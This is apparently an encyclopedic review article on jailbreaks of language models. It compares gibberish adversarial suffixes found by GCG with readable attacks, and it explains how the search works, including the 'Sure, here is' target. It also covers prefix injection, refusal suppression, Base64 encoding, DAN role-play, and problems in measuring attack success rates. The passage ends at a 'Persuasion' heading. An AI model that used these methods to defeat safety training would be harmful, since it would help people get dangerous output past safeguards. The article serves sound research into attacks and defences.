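# Readable and gibberish adversarial prompts, and what each reveals about safety training

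## What are gibberish and readable adversarial prompts?

An adversarial prompt is text designed to make a language model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. Most are jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to answer requests it was trained to refuse, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. Readable jailbreaks use ordinary language to give the model a role to play, invent a pretext or reword the request, and anyone who reads the prompt can see the trick. Gibberish jailbreaks follow the plain request with a string of word fragments and symbols that means nothing to a reader. A computer program finds this string by searching for whatever makes the model most likely to comply.

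Both kinds became subjects of systematic research in 2023. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why hand-written jailbreaks succeed. A few weeks later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that made gibberish suffixes reliable. The two kinds seem to point to different faults. A clever pretext that works suggests a problem with what the model's training covered or prioritized, and gibberish that works suggests a more basic problem with neural networks, but either inference could be wrong.

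### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word or, if necessary, a single letter. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt, so the opening words of an answer shape the rest of it. Any string of characters can be broken down into known tokens, so no input is invalid, and the model computes next-token probabilities for a jumble of symbols just as it does for a sonnet.

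Pretraining, the first stage, teaches the network to predict the next token across a large body of text. It does not teach the network to answer questions or decline them. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives an early example in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with a similar request about gravity. Developers fix this in two steps. First, they train the network on pairs of an instruction and a good response, still with next-token prediction as the objective. Some of these pairs consist of a harmful question and a refusal. In one experiment described in the textbook, Bianchi and colleagues added just 500 such safety examples to a large set of instructions, which substantially reduced the model's harmful output. In the second step, preference training, people or another model compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust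 the network towards the preferred kind.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It comes late in training, and this kind of fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute that pretraining does. The model therefore learns to refuse after it has acquired most of its abilities, though this does not make safety training fragile.

A prompt changes the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, but not its weights. At each layer, the activations for each token form a vector, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Some concepts correspond to a direction in this space, and the further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product of the vector and the direction gives this strength. For example, if the vector had only three entries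 and the direction were (0, 1, 0), the strength would be the vector's second entry. Real directions mix thousands of entries.

Two such directions are relevant to jailbreaks. The strength of the refusal direction controls whether the model refuses, while the harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. By measuring both, researchers can test whether an attack hides the harm in a request or blocks the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

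### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply. Wei and colleagues assumed a strict form of black-box access, in which the attacker uses a chat window and cannot change earlier messages or the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation. Readable attacks need only this access. GCG needs gradients, so its users run it on a model whose weights are public and then try the resulting suffix on other models, hoping that it will transfer, meaning that it will work on them too.

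### How researchers count successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack. The judge, which decides what counts as an answer, can be a human reader, a simple search for stock refusal phrases or, most often now, another language model. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success without scoring its quality, so a useless answer counted the same as a dangerous one.

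The choice of judge can move the numbers a good deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Suppose two models both give way on exactly half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If its mistakes lean one way on the first model and the other way on the second, the reported rates can still come out at 60% and 46%.

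Counting rules do as much damage. A 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat gave GCG a success rate of 31% and gave 89% to a rival technique that merely varied the settings for drawing answers from the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the GCG figure rested on one answer per request, whereas the rival had 392 attempts at each. A request with a 1% chance of success on any single attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, added no attack at all, and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a very random setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%, under a somewhat different judge. (Many of the 160 requests were not very harmful to begin with, which is a further problem with the original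 numbers.)

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense suffixes may cause models to give rambling, invented answers that a judge then mistakes for compliance. This would inflate the success rates of gibberish suffixes relative to those of readable attacks, though the researchers did not measure the effect.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human annotators, who graded 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models under five methods, including GCG, and rated only 1,437 as harmful. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, four widely used judges did little better than chance. However, the annotators saw only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025),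 which studied GCG suffixes without focusing on flagged outputs, found that its own judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time. Both results can be true if judges recognize refusals well but struggle to tell real compliance from something that resembles it. If so, a large gap in success rates is probably real, but a ten-point gap between papers that use different judges is weak evidence of a real difference.

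### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Jurafsky and Martin explain perplexity with a toy language that has three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third at every step has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text, because it always has three equally likely options. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It gives the text "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so the perplexity is 0.04096 to the power −1/5, or about 1.89. This is low because four of the five words were likely. On a text with no red, the same model would have a perplexity of 10.

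English works the same way with a far larger vocabulary. A sentence is much more probable than the same words in scrambled order, and a string of unrelated fragments tends to be less probable still. This is why developers who want to screen out gibberish try perplexity first. However, perplexity depends on both the text and the model, and values from models that divide text into tokens differently can't be compared directly. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers usually compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders tend to use a single strong model for everything.

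### Two meanings of "readable"

"Readable" can mean that a prompt is fluent, meaning it looks like ordinary language, or that a person can explain why it works. Perplexity measures fluency only roughly, since "red red red red" would score very well, and it doesn't show why an attack succeeds.

Gibberish suffixes lack both properties. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes them as "unintelligible and opaque", in contrast to hand-written jailbreaks. Role-play and persuasion prompts have both properties, but a prompt can also have either one without the other.

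Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A request in Base64 looks like noise, but Wei and colleagues (2023) gave a plausible reason why it worked on GPT-4. The model had learned the encoding in pretraining, and its safety training had probably contained nothing so unnatural. In contrast, *GASP* (2024) uses an optimizer to generate suffixes that read like language. Their perplexity stayed low under several different models, so their fluency did not depend on which model measured it. A reader can understand the English in such a suffix and still not know why adding it to a request should change the answer.

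| Kind of attack | Fluent? | Can a person say why it works? | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix | No | No | Automated search, such as GCG |
| Encoded text, such as Base64 | No | Yes | A person's idea |
| Role-play or persuasion | Yes | Yes | A person, or a model that rewrites prompts |
| Fluent string from an optimizer | Yes | No evident reason | Automated methods, such as *GASP* |

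Automated methods don't always produce gibberish, which is why the table includes the last column. *SALSA* (2026), a paper on sampling adversarial suffixes, lists several that produce ordinary prose. PAIR has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves coherent prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates. The distinction between the bottom two rows is not always clear either, because people are good at inventing reasons after the fact for why a fluent sentence persuaded a person or a model. Checking whether such a reason is correct requires an experiment.

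### From adversarial images to adversarial text

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) traces the search for inputs that break neural networks to 2013, when two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently showed that carefully built inputs could fool machine-learning models. To attack an image classifier, the attacker computes how the network's error depends on each pixel (the gradient) and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. A person still sees a stop sign, but the network labels it a speed limit sign. This method doesn't carry over directly to text, because a pixel can be made 1% brighter but a token can only be swapped for a different token. HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020) therefore used gradients only to shortlist promising swaps. Even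 so, as late as 2023 some researchers reported that automatic search could not reliably break safety-trained chatbots. GCG changed that with what Zou and colleagues call a seemingly minor modification, which was to consider swaps at every position in the suffix at each step instead of at just one. In their test, GCG forced the target output 88% of the time, against 25% for AutoPrompt.

Jailbreaks with gibberish suffixes differ from attacks on image classifiers in two ways. An attack on a classifier causes a mistake, whereas a jailbreak draws out something the model can do but has learned to withhold. The change to the image is also typically too small to notice, while a gibberish suffix is obvious. Zou and colleagues nevertheless worried that language models would repeat the history of computer vision, where adversarial examples were still pervasive a decade after their discovery. The best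 defenses in that field saw almost no practical use because they were slow, made the models less accurate and stopped only narrowly defined attacks.

One of the four main explanations for why jailbreaks work comes from that history. Wei and colleagues proposed two more, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, with hand-written attacks in mind. The fourth, shallow alignment, concerns where in an answer safety training takes effect. More than one may be true, and an explanation that fits readable attacks may not fit gibberish ones.

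- Input-space brittleness is the tendency of neural networks to change their output sharply under small or strange changes to the input, whatever their developers trained them to do.
- Competing objectives are at fault when a model's drive to follow instructions outweighs its drive to be safe.
- Mismatched generalization occurs when a model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered.
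- Shallow alignment means that safety training has changed the model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

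## Where does the gibberish come from, and does it mean anything to the model?

The opening words of a chatbot's answer shape the rest of it, so if the answer opens by agreeing to help, the most likely continuation is the help itself. GCG therefore searches for a suffix that makes just the first few words of a harmful answer likely, rather than the entire answer. Zou and colleagues used "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the user's request as the target opening, and left the model to write the rest.

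They rejected the more obvious targets. A complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording, when the model might be more likely to produce many other wordings. The word "Sure" alone would be too loose, because the search could settle on a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke instead, and "Sure" is a good reply to that too.

### The objective and the search

Call the tokens of the prompt, including the suffix, x₁ … xₙ, and the tokens of the target opening y₁ … yₘ. The loss, which the search tries to make as small as possible, is

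L = −log p(y₁ … yₘ | x₁ … xₙ) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x₁ … xₙ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Suppose the target has four tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the loss is 4 × 0.69, or about 2.8. If a better suffix raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.4. At a loss of zero, the model would always open with the target. The search can change only the suffix, so the harmful request stays as the user wrote it.

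The suffix in the original experiments was 20 tokens long and began as arbitrary filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would reduce the loss and shortlists the best 256 for each position, 5,120 in all. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix. It has to run the model because the gradient is reliable only for changes much smaller than a token swap. After 500 steps, it has tested about 256,000 suffixes.

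To find one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests. They got better results when they added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

Their main test subject in 2023 was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG got Vicuna to attempt 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. In a stricter test, the gibberish was the whole prompt, and the model had to produce one particular harmful sentence word for word. GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. The gap was much smaller on ordinary harmful requests, where AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to jailbreak than Vicuna. GCG succeeded on 56% of the behaviors and 57% of the exact sentences, and AutoPrompt on 45% and 3%.

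Oddly, in the same experiments, a single suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2, compared with 56% when they made a suffix for each request separately. Perhaps a suffix that has to work on many requests can't depend on accidents of wording in any one of them, which pushes the search towards something more general. Zou and colleagues also noticed, though only anecdotally, that suffixes made with several requests and several models were more likely to have some recognizable structure.

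### Why the suffixes are unreadable

Like the formula for perplexity, GCG's loss adds up negative log-probabilities, but only for the opening of the answer. It doesn't include the probability of the suffix, so making the suffix more fluent does not in itself lower the loss.

Fluent suffixes are also extremely rare. With 32,000 choices at each of 20 positions, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. If fluent text has a perplexity of 20, the equivalent of 20 equally likely options at each step, then roughly 20²⁰ of these suffixes are fluent. That is about 10²⁶, or one in about 10⁶⁴. Even if a fluent suffix were far more likely than a garbled one to work as a jailbreak, a blind search would practically never find one.

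The count is only part of the explanation, because GCG doesn't pick strings at random. It moves from one string to a neighboring one, so it might stay within English if it started there. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested this with harmless prompts in *Prompts have evil twins*. They took an ordinary prompt, collected 100 of the model's answers to it, and used GCG to find a different prompt that made the same answers likely. Some runs started from arbitrary tokens, and others from a readable prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the answers. Both kinds of run typically ended in gibberish, so the loss is apparently lowest outside English even when the original prompt is harmless.

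They also tried to push the search towards English. When they penalized strings that were not fluent, the match with the original prompt got worse on 70% of the prompts. But when they banned the roughly 15,000 tokens in the vocabulary that don't occur in English text, the match didn't change significantly. The foreign syllables and odd characters therefore seem to be dispensable, at least for this task, and they appear because nothing in the search excludes them.

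### Can models understand garbled text?

None of this shows whether a garbled string means anything. The most direct test comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They took an ordinary text S and looked for a garbled version from which language models could recover it. Formally, they searched for the string x that maximizes

Σ log P(S | x, t)

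where P is the probability that a model produces S when it receives x together with a task t, such as translating the string into natural language. The sum runs over the tasks and over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The search works much like GCG, but it begins with the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them.

Duan and colleagues then gave the garbled texts to other models and asked questions about them in plain English. One set contained 100 facts about things that don't exist, so no model could answer from memory. For example, one text read "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and the model had to say which company launched it. A model might answer such questions by picking out a likely keyword, so the second set contained 100 easy mathematics problems that depend on who has how many of what.

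The control is the starting point of the search, which is the original words shuffled and mixed with stray symbols. Since the control already contains all the words, any advantage over it must come from the search. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

| Form of the text | Invented facts | Simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|
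| Ordinary English | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Garbled by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with stray symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Shuffling lowered the models' scores on the invented facts by 44 points, and the search recovered 26 of those points. On the mathematics problems, it recovered 27 of the 61 points lost. This is strange, because the searched version looks worse to a person than the shuffled one. The garbled text about EcoGardens still contained the company's name and the words "launched" and "initiative", but the French "nouvelles" had replaced "new", and fragments of code filled the gaps. Somehow these changes made the text easier for models to use, including models whose weights played no part in the search.

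Other experiments in the paper suggest that the model picks out the relevant words in the garbled text and uses the question to work out how they fit together, rather than fully decoding the text on its own. Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's internal state changed. Deleting tokens that came from the original text usually changed it most, and deleting most of the others changed it little. The researchers also found that the model's activations on the garbled text became more similar to its activations on the original as it read the question, especially at the words related to the topic.

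Pretraining seems to be enough for this ability. Llama-3-8B without any chat training, given eight worked examples in ordinary English to show the format, solved 42% of the garbled mathematics problems and 87% of the ordinary ones. Chat training on garbled text also works surprisingly well. Duan and colleagues garbled the instructions in 1,000 training examples but left the answers in English. Three models trained on this set did about as well as the same models trained on the readable version, winning 49.7% of head-to-head comparisons on average. Replacing the instructions with random tokens gave much worse results. On a broader set of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 0.76 after training on readable instructions, 0.75 after training on garbled ones and 0.63 after training on random tokens.

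### Were the words there all along?

These results may not explain jailbreaks, because jailbreak suffixes are produced by a different kind of search. Duan and colleagues started from the words of a meaningful text and rewarded the search for keeping the meaning recoverable, so it is not surprising that the result had meaning. The search for a jailbreak suffix starts from exclamation marks and is rewarded for getting a few particular words at the start of the answer, so the suffix may have no meaning to find. The paper's limitations section strengthens this objection by reporting that performance was much worse when the search started without the original words and was banned from using them. The experiment shows that models can recover meaning from badly garbled text, which they would have to do for suffixes to be meaningful, but it doesn't show that jailbreak suffixes are text of that kind.

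The work of Melamed and colleagues goes some way towards answering this, because their search rewarded only the model's behavior. They measured how far a new prompt p was from the original p* by comparing the answers that each produces:

d = E[ log P(answer | p*) − log P(answer | p) ]

The average is over answers the model gives to p*, and d is zero if the two prompts have exactly the same effect. When the original prompt asked the model to describe how stars form, d was 16.3 for GPT-4's readable guess at the prompt and 4.4 for a garbled string. Across 100 prompts, garbled strings that began as GPT-4's guess ended up closer to the original than the guess itself 92% of the time. Strings that began as arbitrary tokens ended up closer than GPT-4's guess 54% of the time.

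The 54% matters more, because it shows that a search that started from scratch, with no reward for meaning, found garbled prompts about as good as a competent paraphrase. But the comparison slightly overstates how good the gibberish is, since GPT-4's guesses sometimes missed details that affect the answer. For example, when the original asked for two ways to aerate soil, the guess left out the number. The difference between 54% and 92% also supports the objection, because it shows how much the search benefits from starting with meaningful words.

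In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a language model continue with a chosen piece of ordinary prose. They then deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens. For their main model, Pythia-6.9B, they collected 208 garbled prompts and could shorten 73% of them without changing a word of the continuation, usually by removing two or three tokens. The search probably included these tokens only because it has to fill a fixed number of slots.

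The researchers could almost never remove or replace the last token, unlike the others, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the garbled prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was typically about as common as a pair in normal text.

They then tried 10,000 substitutes for each of the remaining tokens. Some tokens had hundreds of substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these had little in common with each other. Others had only a few, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output,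 and even among those the link in meaning was only a tendency.

*Prompts have evil twins* appears to contradict some of this. Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts depended more on each of their tokens than ordinary prompts did. However, they replaced every token with the same placeholder for unknown text, which may itself disrupt the prompt, and they counted any shift in the model's probabilities. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of real tokens as replacements and checked only whether the output stayed the same. Replacing a token with the placeholder can easily shift the probabilities even if some real token could take its place without changing the output.

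For comparison, Rakotonirina and colleagues put the original Wikipedia passages through the same treatment and could delete 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. As with the gibberish, the last token mattered most, and the remaining tokens included both replaceable fillers and keywords with a few related substitutes. The model may therefore be processing gibberish the same way it processes normal text. This is less certain for jailbreaks, because most of the models in the study had no chat or safety training. In the one model tuned to follow instructions, only 27% of the garbled prompts could lose any tokens without changing the continuation.

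### Nonsense that produces a chosen text

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran a similar experiment on Vicuna and Llama 2, safety-trained chat models of the time. They used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made a model produce a particular sentence exactly. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench, a set of harmful texts built by Andy Zou and colleagues.

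The harmful sentences were the easiest to elicit. Llama-2-7B produced 55% of them, compared with 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the email sentences. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not extend to prompts so unlike those it covered. Their other results suggest that the ranking may instead reflect length and predictability, since short targets were much easier than long ones and the two easiest sets also had the sentences most predictable to the models. Even so, it is notable that safety training did not make the harmful sentences harder to elicit than headlines. But the prompts contained no harmful request for the model to recognize and refuse, so we can learn little from the test about how a suffix defeats a refusal.

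The search for a nonsense prompt succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was itself a random string of tokens. It works when the target is text the model could plausibly have written anyway. For Wikipedia sentences, Cherepanova and Zou found that nonsense prompts sometimes worked better than a direct instruction to repeat the sentence. On Llama-2-7B, the target's average negative log-probability per token was 0.60 after the nonsense and 1.9 after the instruction, where lower means more likely. On Vicuna, the instruction worked better.

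The nonsense prompts differed from random tokens, to which the models typically replied that the question made no sense. On average, a successful prompt shared only about two tokens with its target, and sharing more didn't significantly help. But prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appeared in the target sentences, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search had found hints about where such sentences would normally appear, which a person can understand once they are pointed out, even though the rest of the prompt is unreadable.

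Cherepanova and Zou also measured how well each token predicts the next one across all of the prompts. By this measure, the nonsense was slightly more orderly than random tokens, about a fifth of the way to natural text. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. This seems like evidence against the prompts meaning something, since a sentence usually survives the loss of a comma. But the test counted a prompt as a failure if even one word of the model's output differed from the target sentence, so a meaningful but imprecise prompt would also fail.

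### What jailbreak suffixes carry

Some jailbreak suffixes contain something like an instruction. Zou and colleagues found one with a phrase that roughly meant "restate the first sentence with 'Sure'". That is close to an English description of the search's objective, though the search started from arbitrary filler. They admit that other suffixes were much less clear.

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a harmless feature, the format of an answer, and tested whether a suffix that produces it would also work as a jailbreak. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless questions as poems, and again as structured lists of points. For each format, they searched for one suffix that would produce it on any question, using no harmful examples. Unlike GCG, their search adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the suffix and then converts them to the nearest real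 tokens, but it also produces a string of tokens that is appended to the request.

On new harmless questions, the poem suffix made Llama-2-7B write poems 88% of the time, and the list suffix made it write lists 87% of the time. On 520 harmful requests, however, the model answered 67.8% of the time with the list suffix and never with the poem suffix. This counts against the idea that models are simply brittle to strange input. The same search produced both suffixes and both strongly affected the model, but only the list suffix broke its refusals, so the difference came from what each suffix conveyed to the model.

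The contrast was weaker on Mistral-7B, which had less safety training. The poem suffix succeeded there on 66.8% of harmful requests and the list suffix on 88.3%. A model with weaker refusals may comply when the prompt includes almost any strong instruction about style.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the harmless poems or the harmless lists, then gave it harmful requests with no suffix. It answered 4.9% of them after training on poems and 72.7% after training on lists, compared with 0.5% after training on ordinary harmless answers. Zhao and colleagues think that fine-tuned models overlearn such a feature at the expense of their safety training, but that doesn't explain why lists weakened refusals so much more than poems did.

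Zhao and colleagues then ran the process in reverse. They searched for suffixes that worked as jailbreaks, added them to harmless questions and looked at the answers. One suffix, which succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2, turned 79% of the harmless answers into bullet points. The researchers suspect that the search arrived at this format because many harmful requests involve step-by-step instructions. Other suffixes produced repetitive answers or answers about programming in BASIC. Several of the most effective suffixes were vectors that correspond to no real tokens, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. The researchers found these features by reading through answers and picking out the suffixes that produced a noticeable style. They concede that the other suffixes may carry no feature, or one that they failed to recognize.

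If suffixes carry instructions, those instructions should be translatable into plain language. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn garbled jailbreaks into fluent ones, then tried both on seven commercial models from the GPT and Claude 3 families. With up to ten attempts per request, the garbled versions succeeded 42.6% of the time and the fluent ones 61.8%. Two further refinements raised the fluent versions' success rate to 81.8%. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to about 14.

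This is weaker evidence than it looks that the garbled prompts had a meaning that could be translated, because the main experiments don't include random strings as a control. A language model set up to produce a jailbreak might produce a good one from any string, in which case the success would be due more to the translator than to the suffix. One of the paper's side experiments makes this less likely. With the same translator and the same target, GPT-4o-mini, the success rate ranged from 25.5% to 65.5% depending on the starting suffix. If the translator had ignored the suffix, the choice of suffix should have mattered much less. Something in the suffix evidently affected the result, though it may have been only a word that happened to steer the translator toward a good jailbreak.

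### Noise or features?

Almost all strings are gibberish, and very few of them work as adversarial suffixes. The search selects the ones that do, so strictly speaking they are not mere noise. When researchers examine these suffixes, they often find keywords, hints about the source of a text or instructions about format.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker view that a string might work because of some quirk in the network unrelated to language, and that the occasional readable fragment might be a coincidence. The same question came up about images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the tiny changes that fool image classifiers are not arbitrary glitches. As Zou and colleagues summarize the theory, images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a very small change to the image can alter.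 For example, a faint texture might be more common in photos of cats than of dogs, even though a person wouldn't rely on it to tell them apart. A classifier that learns to use the texture will be right more often, but an attacker who adds it to a photo of a dog can make the classifier label it a cat.

This theory would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns. An attack that relied on a quirk of one network's weights should not transfer. GCG suffixes worked on some commercial models that weren't used to find them, which is evidence against a pure quirk, but how widely the suffixes transfer is disputed.

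Duan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both apply the idea to language models, but most of the features they found are not non-robust in the original sense. Any reader can recognize a list format, or the word "initiative" in the middle of a garbled sentence. The fragments of "wiki" are closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, since they rely on a statistical association that a writer would hardly think to use. Zhao and colleagues say that they studied features people can identify, and that there may be others that produce no recognizable style.

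Why a suffix works affects what it reveals about safety training. If it works because it carries an instruction about format, it works the same way as a readable attack, and the same instruction in plain English should have a similar effect. The likely fault is then mismatched generalization, meaning that pretraining taught the model to understand garbled instructions but safety training never covered them. If a suffix works through associations that no person could name, input-space brittleness is the better description, even if the associations are real patterns in the training data. There is good evidence for the first explanation for some suffixes. For the many in which nobody has found a recognizable feature, either explanation is still possible.

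## Which failures of safety training do readable attacks exploit?

Many early readable jailbreaks were tricks that users shared online without a theory of why they worked. Wei and colleagues proposed that they exploit two failures in how developers train chatbots, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They used these two ideas to design new jailbreaks, which they tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023.

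### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict on ordinary prompts. A jailbreak can make them conflict with a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or writing very unlikely text.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method they say GPT-4 builds on. In simplified form, its preference training maximizes

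E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, r scores how good the answer y is for the prompt x, and z is ordinary pretraining text. The β term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior, and the γ term penalizes it for getting worse at predicting text. Safety enters this formula only through r, so training always trades safety off against the β and γ terms.

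An example with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. If we ignore the γ term, the best possible π multiplies the earlier model's odds of refusing by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is how much higher a refusal scores than a harmful answer. Suppose this factor is 1,000. If the earlier model refused a plain request once for every 10 times it complied, the trained model will refuse 100 times for every time it complies. But if a jailbreak's wording made the earlier model refuse only once for every 100,000 times it complied, the trained model will still comply 100 times for every refusal, even though refusing earns the same reward in both cases.

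One jailbreak built on this idea, prefix injection, tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. The model follows this instruction because training penalizes it for refusing harmless requests. Once the answer begins with that phrase, a refusal is unlikely to follow. GCG aims for similar openings, but here the attacker asks for one in English. Another jailbreak, refusal suppression, imposes style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Popular role-play prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now") rely on the same conflict by giving dense instructions for playing a character and requiring the character's lines to begin a certain way.

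### Mismatched generalization

The second failure arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may correctly interpret a harmful request that has been translated, split into pieces or reworded with milder synonyms, and answer it instead of refusing.

Base64 counts as a readable attack, although people can't read it at sight, because it works only if the model can read it. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoding. GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests when only the request was encoded, and 6% when only the answer was. The researchers infer that the part of the answer already written also affects whether the model refuses.

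A prompt's readability is a poor guide to the failure it exploits. A Base64 request looks like a GCG suffix but has more in common with a request reworded in plain English. Prefix injection has the same immediate goal as GCG, even though it is written in plain English.

### The test on GPT-4 and Claude

The main test used 32 harmful requests that matched or closely resembled ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models for weaknesses. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, and labeled the answers by hand. The table shows how often each model gave an on-topic answer.

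| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Same instruction, but the opening is "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Best role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of techniques for GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

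The controls are the most important evidence for the theory. A prompt with reversed rules is as long and strange as one with the original rules, but it never worked, so the content of the rules must be responsible. The evidence for prefix injection is weaker because the difference between 22% and 6% is only seven successes versus two out of 32 requests.

Claude resisted every role-play prompt and even refused a harmless question inside one. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude seems to have learned to refuse the role-play format itself. This resistance didn't protect it from the other attacks. On another 317 requests that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked plainly, the best attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

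Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone won't fix either failure. A larger model trained with the same objective has the same conflict, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. The Base64 results support the second point, since the more capable model was more vulnerable. But the best role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4, so a larger model can be less vulnerable to some attacks.

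They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't detect a harmful request written in it. They also suggest that developers may have to introduce human values during pretraining rather than afterwards.

### Persuasion

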